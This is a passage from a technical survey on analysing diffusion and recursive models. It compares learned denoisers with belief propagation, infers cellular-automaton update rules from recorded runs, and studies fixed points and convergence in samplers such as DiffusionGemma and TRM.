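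This makes diffusion worse than older methods on some problems. In some models of disordered magnets, Monte Carlo sampling, which makes many small random changes, is expected to work at temperatures where diffusion and autoregressive sampling fail. In some problems of recovering a signal from noise, diffusion and autoregressive sampling are expected to work where Monte Carlo sampling fails.

### Learned denoisers on random constraint problems

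*Generating from Discrete Distributions Using Diffusions* (Bhatt, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares trained networks with BP as denoisers, which estimate each variable from a partly masked or noisy version of a solution. A denoiser of radius r can use only the part of the factor graph within r steps of the variable it is estimating, where one step joins two variables in the same constraint. Running r rounds of BP from a fixed starting point gives such a denoiser.

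The researchers trained the networks on problems with 50 variables and tested them on problems with 100 to 5,000. They tried radii of 2, 3, 6 and 9 on the smaller problems, and 2 and 3 on the largest. For each setting they generated 500 random problems and counted a success only if the sampler satisfied every constraint.

On 4-SAT, the learned denoisers had nearly the same success rates as BP. The gap was larger on 4-XORSAT, where variables are +1 or −1 and each constraint fixes the product of four of them. The larger gap may reflect training difficulties more than a difference in algorithm. Some masked XORSAT networks did badly when trained on uniformly random solutions from the start, but did better when the researchers began with a biased set of solutions and switched to uniform ones halfway through.

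Continuous diffusion consistently beat masked diffusion, with both BP and learned denoisers. In continuous diffusion, the sampler adds Gaussian noise to the ±1 values and removes it gradually, so each variable receives a little information at every step. Masked diffusion reveals nothing about a variable until it fixes the value completely. The theory predicts these limits on the density:

| Limit | 4-SAT | 4-XORSAT |
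|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 8.05 | 0.5625 |
| Continuous diffusion | above 8.05 | 0.632 |
| Dynamical transition | 9.38 | 0.772 |

At the dynamical transition, the set of solutions breaks into exponentially many separate clusters. Above that density, researchers expect no efficient algorithm to sample 4-SAT solutions evenly, although solutions should exist up to a density of about 9.93. XORSAT is an exception because linear algebra can always sample its solutions, but researchers still expect local methods to fail. These limits describe infinitely large problems, and several rest on conjectures, but the experiments suggest that they are still useful guides at a few hundred variables.

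Masked diffusion fails below the dynamical transition because each fixed variable changes the problem. The problem that remains has its own transition, which can lie at a lower density than the original one. In XORSAT, a short calculation shows where this happens. Let t be the fraction of variables revealed and q the fraction whose values are then determined. A hidden variable is determined if, in at least one of its constraints, the other k − 1 variables all are. The number of constraints on a variable follows a Poisson distribution with mean kα, so

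q = 1 − (1 − t) · exp(−kα·qᵏ⁻¹).

At low densities, this equation has one solution for every t, and q rises smoothly as the sampler reveals variables. Above

α = (1/k) · ((k − 1)/(k − 2))ᵏ⁻²

it has several solutions for some values of t, and q can jump. With k = 4 the limit is 0.5625. There the curve first becomes vertical when the sampler has revealed 35% of the variables, at which point two thirds are determined.

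### The order of unmasking

The limit of 0.5625 applies to filling in the variables in a random order, and Bhatt and colleagues found an order that raises it to 0.772. If x₁ appears in only one constraint, such as x₁x₂x₃x₄ = +1, it should be filled in last, because it can satisfy that constraint whatever values the other three variables take. The procedure then removes x₁ and its constraint, looks for another variable that now appears in only one constraint, and repeats. If this removes every constraint, filling in the variables in reverse order of removal samples every solution with equal probability.

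Choosing the most confident position first gives no improvement on XORSAT. In masked diffusion, BP's belief about each variable is either certain or exactly 50/50, so all undetermined variables have equal confidence. Bhatt and colleagues prove that any order based only on BP's current beliefs has the same success probability as a random one.

On 4-SAT, they instead started with the variables that appear unnegated in many clauses and negated in many others. This worked better than random order, and updating the clause counts as the sampler satisfied clauses helped further. These counts come directly from the factor graph, unlike a confidence score.

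Choosing cells by confidence does help on puzzles where beliefs are more informative. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, tested a 6-million-parameter masked diffusion model on Sudoku. It solved 6.88% of puzzles when it filled in cells in random order and 18.51% when it chose the cell whose top prediction had the highest probability. Choosing by the margin in probability between a cell's top two predictions raised this to 89.49%. An autoregressive model seven times as large, trained on a suitable order for each puzzle, solved 87.18%.

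Comparisons between a network and BP should therefore use the same cell order for both. If the network chooses cells by margin while BP chooses them at random, a difference in success rate is weak evidence of how well either estimates beliefs.

### Masking patterns that are computationally hard

A masked diffusion model trains on every possible masking pattern, and some patterns may be too hard for any efficient algorithm to fill in. Kim and colleagues show this with sequences made of two kinds of token. Latent tokens are independent random values, and observation tokens encode facts about small groups of them, such as whether two latent tokens differ. Generating the latent tokens first is easy, because each observation is then a simple function of known values.

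The reverse can be very hard. If the mask hides all the latent tokens and leaves some observations visible, the model has to find latent values that fit those observations. This is a planted constraint problem, meaning that the constraints are generated from a solution chosen in advance. When the observations show which pairs of latent tokens differ, the task amounts to recovering a hidden graph colouring in which neighbours have different colours.

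With five colours, the graph contains enough information to partly recover the colouring when the average number of neighbours is above about 13.23. Efficient algorithms are expected to succeed only above 16, and no known efficient method works between the two values.

BP can help locate such a gap. Kim and colleagues ran it on a related problem with 10,000 variables, once from the true solution and once from a random state. In the hard range, the first run stayed close to the solution and the second failed to find it. This approach needs a planted solution to start from, so it can identify a hard pattern in test data but can't help a model solve one.

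The hardness result assumes a conjecture from statistical physics. It also concerns masks that leave only a very small fraction of tokens visible, and that fraction shrinks as the number of latent tokens grows. A trained masked diffusion model nevertheless showed a related imbalance on sequences whose observations indicated whether three latent tokens were not all equal. It made larger errors at latent positions than at observation positions. With 100 latent and 200 observation tokens, generating tokens in random order gave 62.84% accuracy on the observations, while an adaptive order gave 88.91%.

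Belief propagation (BP) fails to give the exact answer on a hard pattern, so a network that also fails may still be implementing BP. The analyst should compare the network with BP run from an uninformed start. If both miss the answer, the analyst can check whether they give the same wrong probabilities.

### Equal outputs and different algorithms

Success rates are weak evidence that two denoisers work alike, since their beliefs can differ at every variable and still lead to valid solutions equally often. Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by testing whether their masked samplers sample solutions evenly. Both the BP and the learned versions came fairly close to even, but the test used 4-SAT problems with a density of 2, far below the range where sampling becomes difficult.

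Their networks also had much of BP's structure built in. Each network received the factor graph as input and exchanged information between variables and clauses for r rounds, so training only had to find the update rule. The close match is good evidence that training can find an update about as effective as BP's, but it can't show that a network would learn the graph or the schedule on its own.

The architecture departs from BP's exclusion rule because, in each round, the network computes one vector per variable and sends it unchanged to every clause that contains the variable. Either the networks learned to compensate, or the difference hardly affects success rates on these problems.

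The full probabilities could help to decide between these explanations. In continuous diffusion, let yᵢ be the noisy value of variable i and t the signal level, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean solution. In the exact posterior, raising yᵢ by δ raises the log-odds at i by

2√t · δ / (1 − t),

because yᵢ affects those log-odds only through its own term. At t = 0.5, this is 2.83 per unit of yᵢ. BP has the same slope wherever the neighbourhood is a tree. A network that lets evidence return to its source would usually respond more steeply.

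Natural text has no known factor graph, so even comparing outputs is difficult. Kim and colleagues had no exact predictor for their text experiments, so they compared likelihoods under different token orders instead. An analyst could fit a graph to the model's predictions, but good agreement with BP on that graph might only reflect the fitting. Putting a problem with a known graph into the prompt is safer, but the result would not show how the model writes ordinary prose.

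### An intervention to separate BP from a rival

Garnier-Brun and colleagues' networks are well suited to testing the mechanism, because the tree is known and the networks' outputs already match those of belief propagation (BP). A network could plausibly produce these outputs without BP by copying the visible leaves to the masked position and computing the answer there in one step. BP instead replaces each block of leaves with a message about their common ancestor, and computing the rest of the tree requires nothing else from the block.

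Swapping a block's entire state with one from another sequence would not separate the two. Both mechanisms would respond as if the input had changed, and they agree on all inputs. The test has to create a conflict that no input could produce:

1. Choose a block of four visible leaves and a masked leaf outside it. Find the layer at which a probe can identify the block's common ancestor.
2. Find the part of the state that encodes the ancestor, separately from the part that encodes the individual leaves.
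3. Run a second sequence in which the block has a different ancestor. Copy only the ancestor part into the first run, at all four positions.
4. Compare the prediction for the masked leaf with BP's prediction when the ancestor's message has changed but everything else is the same.

The network's prediction should follow the new ancestor if it works like BP, and stay with the original leaves if it works like the rival. As a control, the analyst should make an equally large change in a random direction, which ought to have little effect. Changing all four positions matters because each may hold its own copy of the message, so altering one copy might shift the result by only a quarter of the full amount.

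A graded message gives a more precise prediction. Write m(a) for the weight that the block's message gives to ancestor a, and g(a, x) for the weight that the rest of the tree gives to that ancestor together with value x at the masked leaf. BP then predicts

p(x) ∝ Σₐ m(a) · g(a, x).

Suppose the masked leaf has a particular value with probability 0.9 under ancestor P and 0.3 under ancestor Q, and the rest of the sequence fits P three times as well as Q. If the analyst sets the message to 50/50, BP predicts 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A network that considers only the more likely ancestor would give 0.9. This version of the test requires a network trained with several leaves masked at once, because a fully visible block always determines its ancestor, so its message is never uncertain.

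A negative result would rule out only the version of BP the analyst tested. Bhatt and colleagues' code stores only the messages from clauses to variables and recovers the messages in the other direction by subtraction. The construction with a 4 × 4 table has no downward messages. Both compute BP's beliefs exactly, so the analyst should write down which intermediate quantities a given version needs before looking for them in the network.

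## Inferring a local update rule, as for a cellular automaton

Belief propagation has a known update rule, so an analyst only has to check whether a network follows it. When no known algorithm fits, the analyst can try to infer the rule from recorded runs. This is most feasible if every position applies the same rule to the states of a few nearby positions, as in a cellular automaton.

The neighbourhood of a cell is the set of cells whose states determine its next state, usually including the cell itself. In one dimension, a neighbourhood of radius r contains the cell and the r cells on each side. The rule table lists the next state for every possible neighbourhood. With two states and radius 1 there are 2³ = 8 neighbourhoods, and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Under the majority rule, for example, each cell takes the value that most of its neighbourhood has:

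| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Read as a binary number, the outputs 11101000 are 232, so this is rule 232.

### From recorded runs to a rule table

To infer a table, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Fix a neighbourhood, ideally from an influence map made on other runs.
2. For every cell and step in the recorded runs, tabulate the neighbourhood and the state that followed it.
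3. Use the table to predict steps from runs that played no part in building it.
4. Enlarge the neighbourhood only if these predictions improve. A larger neighbourhood always fits the original runs at least as well, because it splits each entry into finer ones, but it leaves fewer examples of each.
5. Intervene. Changing a cell inside the neighbourhood should change the outcome as the table predicts, and changing a cell outside it should have no effect.

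If the same neighbourhood leads to different outcomes in a system without randomness, either the neighbourhood is too small or the recorded state leaves something out.

Suppose a ring of eight cells starts as 01001110 and follows rule 232. The first 1 has a 0 on each side, so it disappears, and the ring becomes 00001110. After that, nothing changes. The run shows seven of the eight entries in the rule table, all except the one for the neighbourhood 101, which never occurs. Rule 200 differs from rule 232 only in that entry, so it produces the same run. But rule 232 fills single gaps between 1s, while rule 200 never turns a 0 into a 1.

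Recording the ring for longer would not help, because a settled run repeats the same transitions. If recording started after the first update, the neighbourhood 010 would be missing too, and the record would also fit rule 204, under which no cell ever changes. Held-out runs expose the gap only if they contain 101, so it is better to choose a starting state that does. For example, from 00101100, rule 232 gives 00011100 and rule 200 gives 00001100.

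Gaps are common even in longer, more varied runs. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) uses automata on an 8 × 8 grid whose rule tables have only 18 entries. Eight frames contain 448 transitions, but in about a third of unfiltered runs, later frames depended on an entry that the first eight had not shown.

Later states can sometimes reveal an entry whose immediate outcome is missing from the record. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on automata while withholding the outcome of certain neighbourhoods wherever they occurred. A single step left these outcomes undetermined, but over two steps their effects on visible cells determined them uniquely. Even so, with rule 150, where a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, only 8 of 80 training runs recovered the missing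 entry within 50 passes through the data. This kind of inference can't work in the ring example, because 101 never occurs there and so has no later effects.

### Why text needs a compressed rule

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a radius-1 rule has 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible neighbourhoods. The 23.5 trillion tokens used to train LLaDA MoE v2 would cover less than a fifth of them, even if no neighbourhood repeated. A rule for text therefore has to be a compressed function of features, such as a neighbour's part of speech or whether a bracket is still open.

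The choice of features is a hypothesis that should be tested separately. In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours have 512 possible configurations, but the next state depends only on the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours, so the table needs only 18 entries. Rearranging the live neighbours without changing their number should leave the next state the same. If it doesn't, the smaller table has left out information that affects the outcome.

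The same approach could work for Sudoku. Each cell is constrained by twenty others, which can each be blank or hold one of nine digits, so there are 10²⁰ configurations. If only the set of digits already present matters, there are 512 cases. One candidate rule fills a blank cell with the missing digit when the other eight appear among those twenty cells. To test whether a network follows this rule, an analyst could erase the only copy of one of the eight digits and see whether the cell stays blank.

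### When the rule is known but the computation is not

An analyst can have a complete rule table and still not know how the automaton solves a problem. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das studied this in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* using density classification, a task in which a ring of 149 cells has to settle into all 1s if more than half the cells start as 1, and into all 0s otherwise. Each cell updates based on its own state and the states of the three cells on either side, so the table has 128 entries and each update uses only 7 of the 149 cells. A local majority rule scored zero because it quickly formed blocks of 0s and 1s that then stopped changing.

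The researchers searched for better tables with a genetic algorithm. It started from 100 random tables, kept the best 20 in each generation and bred the others from them. In 11 of 300 searches, the best automata gave the same answer to almost every input. In 280, they looked for a long block of one value and expanded it until it filled the ring. This works because long blocks of 1s are more likely when there are more 1s, but on a larger ring such blocks often occur by chance. The other nine searches found a strategy that holds up better:

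| Example of each strategy | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a block | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Moving boundaries | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The automaton in the second row compares the sizes of neighbouring regions:

1. Areas with mostly 1s become solid 1s, and areas with mostly 0s become solid 0s.
2. Where 1s on the left meet 0s on the right, the boundary stays still.
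3. Where 0s on the left meet 1s on the right, a checkerboard pattern grows between them, by one cell per step in each direction.
4. The checkerboard reaches the far end of the smaller region first and eliminates it. The collision creates a new boundary that moves three cells per step. It catches up with the other edge of the checkerboard, and the larger region takes over.

Crutchfield and colleagues call these boundaries particles. They found the particles by identifying the patterns that fill large areas (all 0s, all 1s and the checkerboard) and filtering these out of the record. They then listed the remaining boundaries, their speeds and the results of their collisions. For this automaton, six particles and six interactions account for nearly everything that happens after the first few steps.

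The list also explains mistakes. A second automaton used almost the same strategy, but its boundaries closed in on 0s half as fast as on 1s. On one input with 52% 1s, it formed an 85-cell block of 1s and a 64-cell block of 0s. Eliminating the 1s took about 85 steps, whereas eliminating the 0s would have taken more than 100, so the larger block disappeared first and the answer was wrong. It would be very hard to predict this error by reading the 128 table entries that produce it.

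A diffusion model might have similar structures. If two parts of a canvas settle on incompatible answers, an analyst could track the border between them over the refinement steps and see what happens when it meets another border.

### Measuring where information moves

Finding particles by eye works for simple patterns. Lizier and colleagues proposed a calculation instead, described in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008). For one cell, one neighbour and one step, the local transfer entropy is

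t = log₂ [ p(next state | own last k states, neighbour's state) / p(next state | own last k states) ].

Local transfer entropy measures how much a neighbour's state helps predict a cell's next state beyond what the cell's own past predicts. If the past gives the actual next state a probability of 0.5 and knowing the neighbour's state raises this to 1, the transfer is 1 bit. The transfer is negative if knowing the neighbour's state lowers that probability. A second version also conditions on the other neighbours.

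In rule 110, a history of k = 6 made the moving patterns stand out from the background, but k = 1 did not. If the history is too short, the measure attributes to a neighbour regularities that the cell's own past would have predicted. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) applies the measure to an evolved density classifier and finds high transfer at its particles, as the account of Crutchfield and colleagues would predict. According to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), averages over a whole run do not reveal these structures, so the values have to stay separate for each cell and step.

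Transfer is different from influence. Inside a checkerboard, a cell's own past predicts its next state perfectly, so the transfer is zero. The update rule still takes the neighbours' states as input at every step, and changing one of them could change the cell's next state. Transfer between two cells can also be high because a third cell drives both. An analyst should therefore use the measure to find interesting places and steps, and then intervene there.

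The measure also needs a lot of data. With two states and k = 6, there are already 256 combinations of past, neighbour and next state. A DiffusionGemma run of about 12 steps has only a few steps with six earlier states, and the vocabulary is far larger than two states, so the calculation would have to use a few coarse features.

### Rules taken from trained networks

A neural cellular automaton replaces the rule table with a small neural network shared by every cell. *RNCA* (Silbernagel, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) uses one to repair medical image masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an organ. At each step, the network computes a correction to each pixel's state from its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. On liver masks with artificial holes, this raised the overlap with the true mask from 0.80 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 for conventional hole-filling. On heart scans, where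 the muscle should form a closed ring, it repaired 8 of 13 broken rings from one segmentation model but only 2 of 8 from another. Silbernagel and colleagues attribute such failures to masks so damaged that repairing them would take long-range reasoning. The design guarantees that the rule is local, but the rule is still a set of network weights acting on hidden numbers.

In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) built each cell's update rule from two-input logic gates. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of the 16 possible operations, so gradient descent can adjust it. Afterwards, each gate keeps only its most probable operation, which leaves an ordinary logic circuit that people can inspect.

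The circuit learned the rule perfectly when trained on all 512 Game of Life neighbourhoods, using 336 of its 3,199 gates. This is much longer than the usual description, in which a cell is live next if it has three live neighbours, or if it is live now and has two. A second circuit learned to turn random cells into a checkerboard within 20 steps, although training compared only the final grid with the target. After pruning, five gates were enough. The circuit also worked on a grid four times larger, and when only a random 60% of cells updated at each step. Producing the outline of a lizard took 577 gates. Miotti and colleagues say that larger tasks remain difficult because training becomes numerically unstable.

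Transformers trained on automata may predict cells by looking up earlier examples in the run instead of applying a fixed rule. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two-layer transformers on continuing runs from automata they had never seen. On deterministic rules, they predicted almost every cell correctly. The first layer gathers the states of the relevant neighbours, which end up far apart when the grid becomes a sequence of tokens. The second layer finds earlier cells with the same neighbourhood and uses the states that followed them. Blocking attention to the positions this account predicts lowered accuracy, while blocking the same number of random positions had little effect.

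These networks have learned to infer a rule from each prompt. An analyst who pooled transitions from several prompts would therefore mix different rules in one table and might wrongly conclude that the network was noisy.

High accuracy on single cells is also weak evidence for a rule. Guo and Liu trained a convolutional network, which looks at small patches of a grid, to continue runs from unseen automata. It predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but got only 18.9% of eight-frame continuations entirely right. Each continuation has 512 cells, so even with 99.9% accuracy per cell, about two in five would contain an error if errors were independent. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) reports that performance drops when a model has to predict several steps ahead without the intermediate states. An inferred rule should be tested the same way, by running it for many steps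 on its own output.

### The local theory of image diffusion

The most successful local account of a diffusion model does not start from recorded runs. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived the rule from the network's design. A diffusion model that removed noise perfectly, given its training set, could only reproduce training images. A convolutional network can't do this, because each pixel sees only a limited neighbourhood and every location uses the same weights. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible update under these two constraints. Leaving aside the edges of the image, the estimate of a pixel's clean value is

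Σ_P w(P) · centre(P), with w(P) ∝ exp( −‖y − aP‖² / (2(1 − a²)) ),

where y is the noisy patch around the pixel, P runs over all patches of the same size in the training images, and a is the fraction of the original signal that remains. Training patches that resemble the noisy patch get more weight, wherever in an image they come from.

When the theory and trained convolutional networks of one type started from the same noise, the theory explained 90% to 96% of the variation in the networks' pixel values in the median image, depending on the dataset. Only the size of the neighbourhood was fitted to the networks. It shrinks as the noise disappears, and late in the run it is less than about five pixels wide. This explains why the networks sometimes draw trousers with three legs, since distant parts of the image form without any information about how many legs there are.

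Under the theory, if the training set contains one black image and one white image, and each pixel's update depends only on its 3 × 3 patch, the finished images are those in which every pixel matches the majority of its patch. Each finished image is therefore a fixed point of a two-dimensional majority rule.

The theory predicts individual images very well, but its rule refers to every patch in the training set. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) asks whether a simpler description could use a few parameters instead of the training data. The theory also fits less well for a network with attention layers, where it explained about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for a baseline that reproduces whole training images.

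Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the theory to discrete symbols, which brings it closer to text. When noise consists of random symbols, as in DiffusionGemma, the weight of a training patch becomes

w(P) ∝ exp(−β · d), with β = ln( 1 + αK/(1 − α) ),

where d is the number of positions at which the patches differ, K is the number of symbols and α is the probability that a symbol has escaped the noise. With K = 2 and α = 0.5, β is ln 3, so each mismatch divides the weight by 3.

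On small photographs with two grey levels and 3 × 3 patches, the theory's most likely symbol matched a trained network's 98.4% of the time. With eight grey levels and 7 × 7 patches, agreement fell to 82.5%. The number of possible patches rises from 512 to about 10⁴⁴, while the 5,000 training images contain only about 5 million patches.

The formula would work much worse on text. With K = 50,000 and α = 0.5, each mismatch divides the weight by 50,001, so the formula almost amounts to looking up exact phrases. It also penalizes a synonym as much as an unrelated word. Bechara and colleagues list structure within the vocabulary as future work.

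For masked diffusion, the optimal rule is an exact lookup of the visible symbols, which is undefined when no training patch matches. Trained models still make sensible predictions then, so Bechara and colleagues fitted β to the network instead of deriving it. They also checked whether fitting β could make the rule match anything. On handwritten digits, the average divergence between rule and network was 0.016. It rose to 0.311 when they shuffled which centre went with which patch, and to 0.438 when they fitted the rule to untrained networks. The fitted rule therefore describes something the network learned, but it doesn't explain why β takes the value it does.

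### Applying the method to diffusion language models

In a diffusion language model, attention chooses each position's neighbourhood by content. Information can also cross the whole canvas in a single refinement step, so the neighbourhood is not guaranteed to have a small radius. An influence map that looks local does not prove that the rule is local, since much of the locality measured in HRM and TRM may come from positions influencing themselves. A useful rule would need to predict both which positions a given position reads and what it does with their contents. The blocking experiment of Kazemian and colleagues is a good model for testing the first prediction.

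The inferred rule should predict the network's token probabilities, which the network computes before the sampler draws any tokens. Sampling is random, so the same canvas can lead to different tokens even if the rule is correct.

The sampler needs its own rule, which is usually not local. DiffusionGemma's entropy limit applies to the accepted positions as a group, so if one becomes less certain, the sampler may reject another even though nothing has changed at that position. Someone who tabulated only tokens would mistake this effect of the sampler for a message passed by the network between the two positions.

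The rule may also change during a run. DiffusionGemma's temperature falls from step to step, and Kamb and Ganguli needed a different neighbourhood size at each noise level. An analyst should therefore test a rule inferred from early steps on late ones before assuming it holds for the whole run.

The order of updates can matter as much as the rule. Guo and Liu trained diffusion models to continue runs from unseen automata. The models completed 4.7% of runs correctly when the sampler refined all eight future frames together, using 49 network calls. With the same weights and 48 calls, they completed 76.3% when the sampler finished each frame before starting the next. The network had learned a good approximation of the one-step rule but failed to apply it under joint refinement. Order matters less when later states don't have to be built one step at a time. On simulated billiards, a similar model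 scored 99.2% with joint refinement and 100% frame by frame.

Recursive puzzle solvers suit this method better than language models because they use only a few symbols, repeat the same schedule and draw no random samples. But their hidden vectors also carry information between steps, so a rule table built only from the visible digits may be incomplete.

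## Measuring convergence and interpreting fixed points

An analyst can repeatedly apply an inferred update rule, or the trained network itself, and observe whether the state stops changing, enters a cycle or keeps changing without repeating. If the state stops changing, that is only weak evidence that the answer is finished or correct. Even belief propagation can converge to inexact beliefs, because its fixed points are stationary points of the Bethe free energy.

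One refinement step F maps the state s to F(s). A fixed point is a state s* that the step leaves unchanged, so F(s*) = s*. It is attracting if repeated steps converge to it from every state close enough to it. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which they converge to it.

F is a contraction on a set of states if it never leads out of the set and always brings two states closer together by at least a constant factor:

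‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ ≤ η‖s − s′‖, with η < 1.

On a closed set, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and every starting state converges to it. After n steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most ηⁿ times the initial distance.

The Jacobian gain measures how the next step changes the size of a tiny disturbance to a single state s. If J is the matrix of derivatives of F at s, and d is a unit vector, the gain along d is ‖Jd‖. A disturbance along d grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The gain can be small in one direction and large in another.

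### Two positions that copy each other

Suppose each of two positions copies the other's value, and they start at (0, 1). If both update together, the state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. If they take turns, the state stops changing after one update, at (1, 1) if the left position updates first and (0, 0) if the right one does.

Damping also stops the swapping. A damped update moves only part of the way to the new state:

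s ← ηF(s) + (1 − η)s.

With η = ½, the state goes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and stays there. This works for beliefs and hidden vectors but not for tokens, which have no halfway values.

The eigenvalues of the swap explain the result. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. The swap leaves (1, 1) unchanged, with eigenvalue 1, and reverses (1, −1), with eigenvalue −1. Damping turns each eigenvalue λ into 1 − η + ηλ. At η = ½, the eigenvalue −1 becomes 0, so the difference between the positions vanishes in one step. The eigenvalue 1 stays at 1, so their average never changes.

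All these schedules have the same fixed points, which are the states in which the positions agree. But they end at different fixed points, so the final state depends on the schedule as well as the rule.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, apply a more general version to looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at a fixed point has a real part below 1, then any sufficiently small η makes the damped update converge from nearby states. Damping does not change which states are fixed points. The result specialises classical theory, as they acknowledge. For each eigenvalue, "sufficiently small" means

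η < 2(1 − Re λ) / |1 − λ|².

An eigenvalue of −1.2 makes an undamped oscillation grow by 20% per step, but half-step damping changes the eigenvalue to −0.1. The same damping changes an eigenvalue of 1.2 to 1.1, and no amount of damping brings it below 1. Damping can therefore stop overshooting but not steady growth in one direction. The copying example narrowly fails the theorem's condition because it has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which also gives it a line of fixed points.

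Movahedi and colleagues built a model that uses convergence to decide when to stop. It measures the residual

r = ‖s − F(s)‖ / ‖F(s)‖,

where the norm is the largest absolute entry, and stops when r falls below a threshold. If the residual stops improving for several steps, the model reduces η.

An analyst should also use this residual, because damping can make movement misleading. The damped state moves by η(F(s) − s), so with η = 0.01, a state that changes by 0.1% per step can still have a residual of about 10%. The model also stops when η becomes very small, which can happen before it reaches a fixed point.

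The recording interval also affects whether a state appears to have converged. In the copying example, recording only every second step would show no change. One refinement step of TRM runs its network 21 times, so a state that repeats from step to step may still change within each step.

### Plain masked diffusion always stops

In plain masked diffusion, the canvas converges trivially. The sampler commits at least one token at each step and never changes it, so a canvas of L positions settles within L steps whatever the network predicts, even with random weights. The final canvas is a fixed point even if the model committed to a wrong answer early.

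The sampler in *CAI-DLLM* (Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos, 2026) commits a token when the model's confidence passes a threshold or when the position has used up its budget of 8, 32 or 64 steps. In the second case, the token stops changing because the position has no steps left.

Changes in predictions and hidden states at masked positions are more informative. Amin and colleagues measured both in LLaDA on 1,319 school mathematics problems. From one step to the next, hidden vectors changed by about 2–3% of their length in the early layers and 6–14% in the deep layers. A token counted as stable once its top prediction had stayed the same for three steps in a row. Tokens with a first-step confidence above 0.5 typically became stable by about step 5, and those below 0.25 by about steps 30 to 50.

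Cosine similarities, such as the 0.96 to 0.99 that Zhong and colleagues found for LLaDA, can make such changes look smaller than they are. For two vectors of equal length, the relative change is √(2 − 2·cos), so a similarity of 0.99 means a 14% change and a similarity of 0.96 means a 28% change.

Both measurements average over positions, including those where the token is already fixed. Anyone repeating either one should track only masked positions and stop tracking each position when the sampler commits it. Otherwise, part of the apparent settling comes from the sampler fixing tokens.

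DiffusionGemma can reject any token at any step, so stopping before its 48-step limit is some evidence of convergence. But its falling temperature sharpens beliefs even if the network's scores stay the same. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 0.8, the same scores give 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.4. An analyst should therefore check whether the scores have stopped changing, not just the beliefs.

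### Self-conditioning as a fixed-point iteration

Self-conditioning is a natural place to look for fixed points, because each prediction depends on the last. In *Self-Conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-Point Flows*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study it in flow language models, which turn noise into text by moving continuous vectors along a path from time 0 to time 1. At each time t, the network D takes the current noisy vectors x and its previous guess z at the clean text. Holding x and t still gives the iteration

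zʲ⁺¹ = Dₜ(x, zʲ).

Yoo and colleagues prove that this iteration converges to a unique fixed point if D is a contraction in z. They assume the contraction, but also show that training encourages something close to it. In their training setup, z contains no information about the clean text that x lacks. A perfect network would therefore ignore z and give the same output for every previous guess, which satisfies the assumption trivially.

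In two trained models, ELF and LangFlow, the distance to a reference fixed point shrank with more iterations, and the text became more probable according to another language model without becoming less varied. An ordinary sampler does one iteration at each time step, starting from its guess at the previous step. This warm start gave better text than starting from zero with one iteration, but the two starts gave equally good text with 100.

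This is good evidence that repeated self-conditioning tends to settle in these models, but it does not establish that the fixed point is unique. Two starts could lead to different fixed points that produce equally good text, so comparing the settled vectors themselves would be a better test. Yoo and colleagues found the reference point with 200 damped iterations. Damping can stabilise a fixed point that the plain update would move away from, but here the plain iterations approached the same point.

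A real run also never holds the noisy state x and the time t fixed. Both change together with the carried prediction, which is why *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the fixed-point account a "held-state view."

Applying the idea to DiffusionGemma would require freezing the canvas and the temperature and updating only the self-conditioning vectors. The argument about a perfect network would not apply there, because those vectors hold information that the canvas has lost and that even a perfect network might use.

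### TRM after 512 steps

In a recursive model, nothing outside the network forces the state to settle, so a wrong answer at the step limit could mean that the model has failed or that it has not finished. Krishna, Singh and colleagues separated these cases in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (September 2026) by running TRM for 512 refinement steps instead of its usual 16, with the same weights. They used 1,000 hard Sudokus from a list collected on a players' forum.

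| Version of TRM | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 | Solved later, out of those unsolved at step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 283 of 408 |
| MLP (fixed connections between cells) | 74.4% | 91.9% | 175 of 256 |
| Attention, from another training run | 52.1% | 72.6% | 206 of 479 |

In the two main models, more than two thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. In the third model, only 43% were, so the share varies considerably between training runs.

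In these percentages, a puzzle counts as solved from the first step at which the whole grid was right. This hardly inflates them, because the models rarely lost a solution. The main attention model lost 16 of its 875 solutions but had recovered all of them by step 512, and the MLP model never lost one.

To measure motion, the researchers divided the change in each state by its previous length. At step 16, the median change in the attention model's working state was 0.025 for puzzles it had already solved and 0.763 for those it would solve later. Motion therefore separated solved from unsolved puzzles very well. It was much less useful for predicting which unsolved puzzles the model would later solve, because their motion at step 16 was similar to that of puzzles it never solved.

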